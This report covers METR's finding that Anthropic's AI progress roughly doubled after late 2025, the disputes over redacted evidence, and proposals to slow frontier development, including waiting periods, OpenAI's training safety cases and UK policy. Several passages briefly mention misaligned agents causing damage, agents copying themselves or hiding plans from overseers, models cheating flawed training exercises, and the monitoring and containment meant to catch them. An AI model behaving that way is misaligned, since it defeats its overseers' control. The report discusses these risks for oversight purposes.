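nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests what one of these causes might be. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then also began improving about twice as fast. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time to help much with research. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's speed-up could not be the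 same change in training, arriving a year later.

This is a serious objection because it explains both the size of the change and why the whole industry did not speed up twice. If a new training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic should now improve at a steady, faster pace, as OpenAI did after 2024. If AI's help is the main cause, as in METR's account, the pace could rise again if that help keeps growing. There is only about a year of data since the change, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

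METR answers partly that the cause can change over time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 and that this share has grown. For example, a better training method might have raised the pace in late 2025 and then begun to yield smaller gains, while AI assistance grew enough to keep the pace up. Anthropic's August report gave a similar account.

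The 80% figure is a judgement, and METR calls it very uncertain. Ruling out training compute makes AI a more likely explanation, but does not show how much of the remaining increase AI caused. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but also with a smaller contribution. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. A company could test this directly by having some teams work without AI for several weeks and comparing their progress with other teams', but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to want to.

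Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that METR had concluded AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. Anthropic therefore had not yet met the threshold's alternative condition, which requires models that can replace all of its researchers.

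### How far to trust the staff

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had estimated a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. The number is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a demanding definition of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, under which AI would have to be as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

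People may also include low-value tasks when they estimate how much AI speeds them up. In its own survey, published in May, METR (2026) found median estimates of a threefold increase in people's speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Such memories are unreliable, but they fit METR's view that AI contributed less to the speed-up at the start than it does now.

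The amount of code is a more objective measure. Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person implies that AI coding agents have more than doubled its researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code. He notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

A simple model shows why a large increase in code could imply a much smaller increase in research. Suppose coding and other work matter equally, so that

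research output = √(code × other work).

Eight times as much code with no change in other work would raise research output 2.8-fold. If half of the code were unnecessary, output would only double.

The pace of AI progress would rise by even less. In the formula from Todd's estimates, the pace equals productivity to the power of 0.39, so a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes progress 1.5 times as fast, a sixfold gain makes it twice as fast, and a 12-fold gain makes it 2.6 times as fast. The staff polls could therefore overstate the productivity gain by a factor of two and still fit a doubling of the pace, but if they overstated it by a factor of four, the pace would have risen only about 1.5-fold. The polls are consistent with METR's conclusion but add little support for it.

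### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Its public report has a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

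METR acknowledges that this makes its work hard to check. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, given the stakes.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

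That argument is reasonable for particular research methods, but less convincing for a rough figure such as the share of the gain that came from better algorithms, which would do little to help a competitor copy it. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions covered methods and how many covered rough figures. Anyone can check METR's finding that Anthropic sped up against Epoch's public index, where nostalgebraist says the speed-up is visible. But most of the evidence for METR's findings that AI caused the speed-up, and that nothing is likely to slow it down soon, is hidden.

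Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier review because the reviewers saw less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing. However, the reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The November assessment went much deeper, so it contained much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

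Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic to get it. A less confrontational option would be to give a second independent group the same access and have it reach its own conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two groups agreed, the public would have more reason to trust their conclusions, even though the evidence stayed secret.

### Had Anthropic already passed the threshold in July?

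METR published a companion review of what Anthropic had said about automated research in August. Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a fuller, private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

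METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it hid how close to two the company thought the acceleration was, because "less than two" could describe an estimate of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

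The leading indicator seems to have given useful early warning. It showed a near-doubling in August, while Anthropic's later estimates were lower. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. The benchmark trend reached 1.9 only when METR added the newest internal models. This is one case, and the figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but it supports acting on leading indicators before benchmarks confirm them.

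Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It issued its prospectus on 26 October, while METR was still working at the company, and amended it on 2 and 10 November. A faster pace might attract investors but alarm regulators, so Anthropic had commercial reasons both to emphasise the speed-up and to play it down. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", which would include where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking.

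Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's report and the company's policy. Anthropic reached the same conclusion that month. It also admitted that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

On METR's central figures, though, Anthropic did not clearly meet the condition that progress be twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. METR thinks other causes contributed to the speed-up. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other 20% would have happened anyway. The table compares the actual pace with what it would have been without AI.

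| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace without AI's contribution | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2-fold |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6-fold |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7-fold |
| 2.7 times | 1.34 times | 2-fold |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1-fold |

On this reading, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before for AI to have doubled the pace. METR would not be surprised if progress were that fast, but its best estimate is about twice as fast.

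Anthropic can still justify its decision, because the policy also counts an expected acceleration. If the pace is already close to the threshold and AI's share of the work keeps growing, waiting for a more precise measurement would defeat the purpose of an early warning. METR found no sign that a lack of algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it said that its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times and that it was not confident in its conclusion. METR sees a "significant risk" that progress will accelerate further, which is a weaker claim than the threshold's requirement that this seem likely.

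The harm from recognising an acceleration late depends on how fast capabilities are improving. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 1.7-fold in the just under four months from mid-July to early November. Anthropic had already begun some of the security work that the threshold requires, which reduces the harm from the delay. Other companies, and defenders who relied on the public report, did not have this advantage.

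### What the speed-up means for dangerous capabilities

METR did not measure hacking, biology or persuasion separately in its estimate of the pace. The AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR is less sure that Anthropic has sped up on broader or vaguer ones. One company's index is therefore a reason to check each dangerous domain for a change of pace, but not to assume that all four have sped up by the same amount.

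The inference is strongest for cyber-offence, because a program can check whether an attack worked. If progress in hacking sped up in proportion to the index, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.5 months at Anthropic's rate, or 3.4 months at the reported rate for all developers. A threshold four doublings away would then be 10 or 13 months off instead of 19. These figures are only a guide to what to look for. AISI's estimate covers models up to February 2026, so it already includes the first months of Anthropic's speed-up, and OpenAI's models produced the most striking hacking results of the autumn.

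Faster progress on programming tasks would help an autonomous agent set up a copy of itself on a new computer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the agent could hide a long plan from its overseers.

In biology, faster progress could soon produce models that don't give the kind of bad advice that held novices back in the Active Site trial, but a person would still have to do the laboratory work.

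The inference is weakest for persuasion. An index built mostly from checkable tasks contains almost no information about whether a conversation changes someone's mind. Better post-training has made models more persuasive before, and faster research could improve post-training further, but developers would have to aim for persuasion or achieve it by accident.

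## 2025 to December 2026: laws and proposals that respond to the pace of progress

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for the speed of AI progress, can reword it, and decides for itself whether it has reached that threshold. A law could bind every developer to the same threshold, but the main laws on advanced AI do not yet contain one. The duties they impose depend on dates, computing power, capability levels and incidents. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules that come closer to limiting the speed of progress.

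### What existing rules require, and when

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to be one that could cause large-scale harm if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025.

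A company that signs must divide each risk into tiers based on what models can do, and say which safeguards each tier requires. It must also assess a model fully before release and run lighter tests at "trigger points" during development. The company chooses these points, which can be dates, amounts of training computation, stages of development or changes in the tools a model can use, so it can combine the compute and calendar rules of the first company frameworks.

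The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but the company must explain its assumptions. Of these rules, this one comes closest to a duty about speed, because the estimate requires assuming a rate of progress.

If progress speeds up, such an estimate can quickly go out of date. A tier that the company expected to reach in 16 months might be only nine months away, and the company might reach it before the next review of its framework, which the code requires at least every 12 months. A company should review its framework sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A faster pace could be such a reason, if the company notices it.

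California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a different deadline for reporting incidents.

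| What the duty depends on | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI Act presumes risk above 10²⁵ operations | Covers models above 10²⁶ operations | Covers models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Calendar | Framework review at least yearly | Yearly review, internal-use summary normally every three months | Yearly review |
| Capability level | Tiers that the company defines | Thresholds that the company defines | Thresholds that the company defines |
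| Incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Speed | Estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | None | None |

SB 53 would not require a developer to announce that its pace of progress had doubled. The developer might have to mention the change when summarising the risks of internal use, but only if it judged that the faster pace affected those risks.

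In September 2026, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, the accord gave AI companies permission to agree on safety standards together and called on them to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Neither measure depends on how fast capabilities are growing.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In June, both companies had raised the idea of a slowdown. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, though Scientific American found that the proposal had few specifics. OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow development when safety work needed to catch up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

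Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was starting to help build its own successors, and that agents more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He argued that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models became that dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

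Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of AI progress, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. Anthropic committed to the first of these proposals.

On 30 November Amodei turned this plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a general pause but argues that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the model, and regulators could block its training,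 internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks.

Amodei proposes two further measures that would directly affect the pace. In the first, a qualified government agency would set capability thresholds that developers could not pass without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a limit on computing power but does not suggest values for the thresholds. The second is a mandatory delay before a new model can help build better ones.

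### How a waiting period would limit self-improvement

Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its own successors without people, but may soon be able to. He therefore suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for any new frontier model that is significantly more capable than existing ones. During that time, the developer could use the model for safety work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

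An invented example shows why a fixed wait might help. Suppose the first generation takes 120 days to build, and each model then helps researchers build the next one in 30% less time. The generations take 120, 84, 59 and 41 days, and so on. The time needed for n generations is

120 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7ⁿ⁻¹) = 400 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) days.

This total never reaches 400 days, however many generations there are, so in theory an endless series of better and better models would arrive in just over a year.

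Now suppose researchers have to wait w days after finishing each model before they start on the next. They finish the nth model on day

400 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + w × (n − 1).

The second term keeps growing, so only a limited number of generations fit into any period. With a 60-day wait, the tenth model arrives on day 929 instead of day 389.

But under Amodei's rule, researchers could use an older model to start work on the next one during the wait. In this example, 60 days of work with the previous model achieves as much as 42 days with the new one, so at first the wait delays each generation by only 18 days.

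| Waiting period | None | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models finished in 400 days if work stops during the wait | No limit | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Models finished in 400 days if older models keep helping | No limit | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Day the fifth model is finished if work stops | 333 | 389 | 573 | 693 |
| Day the fifth model is finished if older models keep helping | 333 | 350 | 399 | 426 |

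A 60-day waiting period would keep the pace of progress from becoming infinite, even with older models helping, because in any 60-day period researchers could use only models that already existed when it began. But progress could still accelerate, because the gaps between generations could continue to shrink.

The example unrealistically assumes that every generation brings the same 30% saving. Improvements may get harder to find, and training a large model takes weeks even if AI does all the research instantly. A real feedback loop would therefore probably be slower than this one, with or without a wait.

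A waiting period has a practical advantage over Anthropic's speed threshold because it doesn't require anyone to measure the pace of progress. A 14-day wait makes little difference when a model generation takes four months, but a large difference when it takes three weeks. Deciding which models the wait should cover is difficult. If it applies only to significantly more capable models, a series of small improvements might never trigger it unless an agency compared each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

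### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that safety, security and alignment work is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the example above, with older models still helping, the 14-day wait would delay the fifth model by 17 days.

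Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then.

The company used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and is moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

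In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine. Anthropic has since moved experienced staff and postponed a major training run, and these sacrifices are some evidence against his view. But outsiders don't know how long training would have taken without the delay or how much Anthropic gained by doing other research in the meantime. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic went on announcing more powerful models after Amodei's September essay.

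### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI would rather control how training proceeds than impose a fixed wait. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September that older company frameworks had focused on the release of finished models and that developers now needed rules for building them. He agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, but said "pacing" did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

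Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run would cover three kinds of protection. Alignment training should avoid rewarding a model for bad behaviour, containment should keep it inside its test environment, and monitoring should catch harmful actions as they happen. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

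In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu describes how the company intends to review these documents. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the team running the training has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole.

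This kind of rule responds to speed indirectly. If OpenAI started large runs twice as often, it would have to write twice as many safety cases. Training would slow down if reviewers could not keep up, unless the company made the reviews less thorough. The people with vetoes all work for OpenAI and would feel pressure to keep pace with competitors.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of finished models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure they would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a huge improvement.

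### A shared measure of progress

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even an AI with the right goals could be uncontrollable if people could not understand it. Before passing each capability threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, this would include showing that they could still monitor their models. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

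OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

For example, a model that gave the next three words probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5% has a perplexity of 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

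Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress. OpenAI has published its perplexity figures over time. If other companies did the same, outsiders could track how fast each company is progressing as well as how advanced it is.

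But perplexity could miss a change of pace. Pachocki acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Epoch AI found the clearest speed-up after 2024 in reasoning models, so a threshold based on perplexity alone might not have detected it. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

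Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale, but the two companies disagree about who should enforce the limits. OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between developers and does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants a law because one careless developer could endanger everyone. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could settle how to measure progress even without the power to punish anyone.

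### Competitors and China

A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

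On Amodei's figures, one six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. Three 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead if work stopped completely during them and Chinese developers kept their pace. The loss would be smaller if American researchers kept working with older models. Amodei would also protect the lead by restricting chip exports, guarding against the theft of models and limiting China's remote access to data centres.

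Mowshowitz, responding to the second essay, thinks the American lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei allows. He asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The question is fair, because competition with China is a reason to oppose only a pause that China doesn't join. Amodei also opposes stopping because he values AI's benefits and believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz says the essay does not justify that belief.

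### Could anyone check that companies had slowed down?

An agreement will not last if its members suspect each other of cheating. A waiting period is easier to check than a promise to be careful, since an inspector could examine computer records to see which models a company used on which projects. But the company controls those records, so inspectors would need extensive access.

Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. But Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not granted the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy a law on risk reports without being candid. Anthropic, for example, wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Giving inspectors full access under a duty of secrecy would help,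 though the public would still have to trust the inspectors.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents to find and repair flawed reinforcement learning exercises, so that models do not learn to cheat. Anthropic is improving its exercises and training data for the same reason. This is useful safety work, but better exercises can also make models more capable. If Anthropic let a new model do this work during the 14-day wait, the exemption could undermine the rule.

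A list of permitted projects, agreed in advance with outside evaluators, would reduce the problem. For instance, evaluators could allow a new model to look for security holes but make it wait before changing the data used to train its successor. Banning all work on the new model would remove the ambiguity but also delay research that might make it safer.

### What delay costs and what it gains

Amodei entered AI research hoping to speed up the search for medical treatments, and slower progress would postpone such benefits. His waiting period would delay only the improvements that later models would bring, because doctors and biologists could still use any model that has passed its safety checks.

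The benefit is also limited. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait would delay the fifth model by 66 days if older models kept helping, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. A delay of a year or two would have to come from his capability thresholds, and the time they gained would depend on where an agency set them. Extra time also helps only if people use it. A six-week delay that lets a company fix serious security holes is worth more than a longer one during which it does nothing.

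Some critics think no delay of this kind goes far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites safety experts who say Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Under a ban, officials would not have to keep adjusting a limit on the pace of AI progress, but they would still have to define and detect the banned capability.

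### Washington and London

Amodei's plan depends on a government that does not want to slow down. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails. According to Punto Informatico, a law has better prospects in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

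States could act instead, unless Congress stopped them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also argues that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through negligence. Under these conditions, even a weak federal law would leave room for stricter state laws and negligence lawsuits.

The British government has taken the opposite position from Trump's. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it might build itself without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to disclose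 risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check the developers' work, and safeguards to keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham relied on a letter from AISI, which believed, but was highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, or more than six times the monthly average for that period. Some of the rise could come from people looking harder for signs of AI or reporting attacks more readily, but the rise is much larger than the growth in AI's measured hacking ability would suggest.

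Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also require operators of essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Incidents rather than the pace of AI progress would trigger this duty, but it could give the government earlier and more consistent data on whether real attacks were becoming more frequent.

Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. He acknowledged that the world needed to act sooner, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so that governments can start discussing them before Britain's summit.
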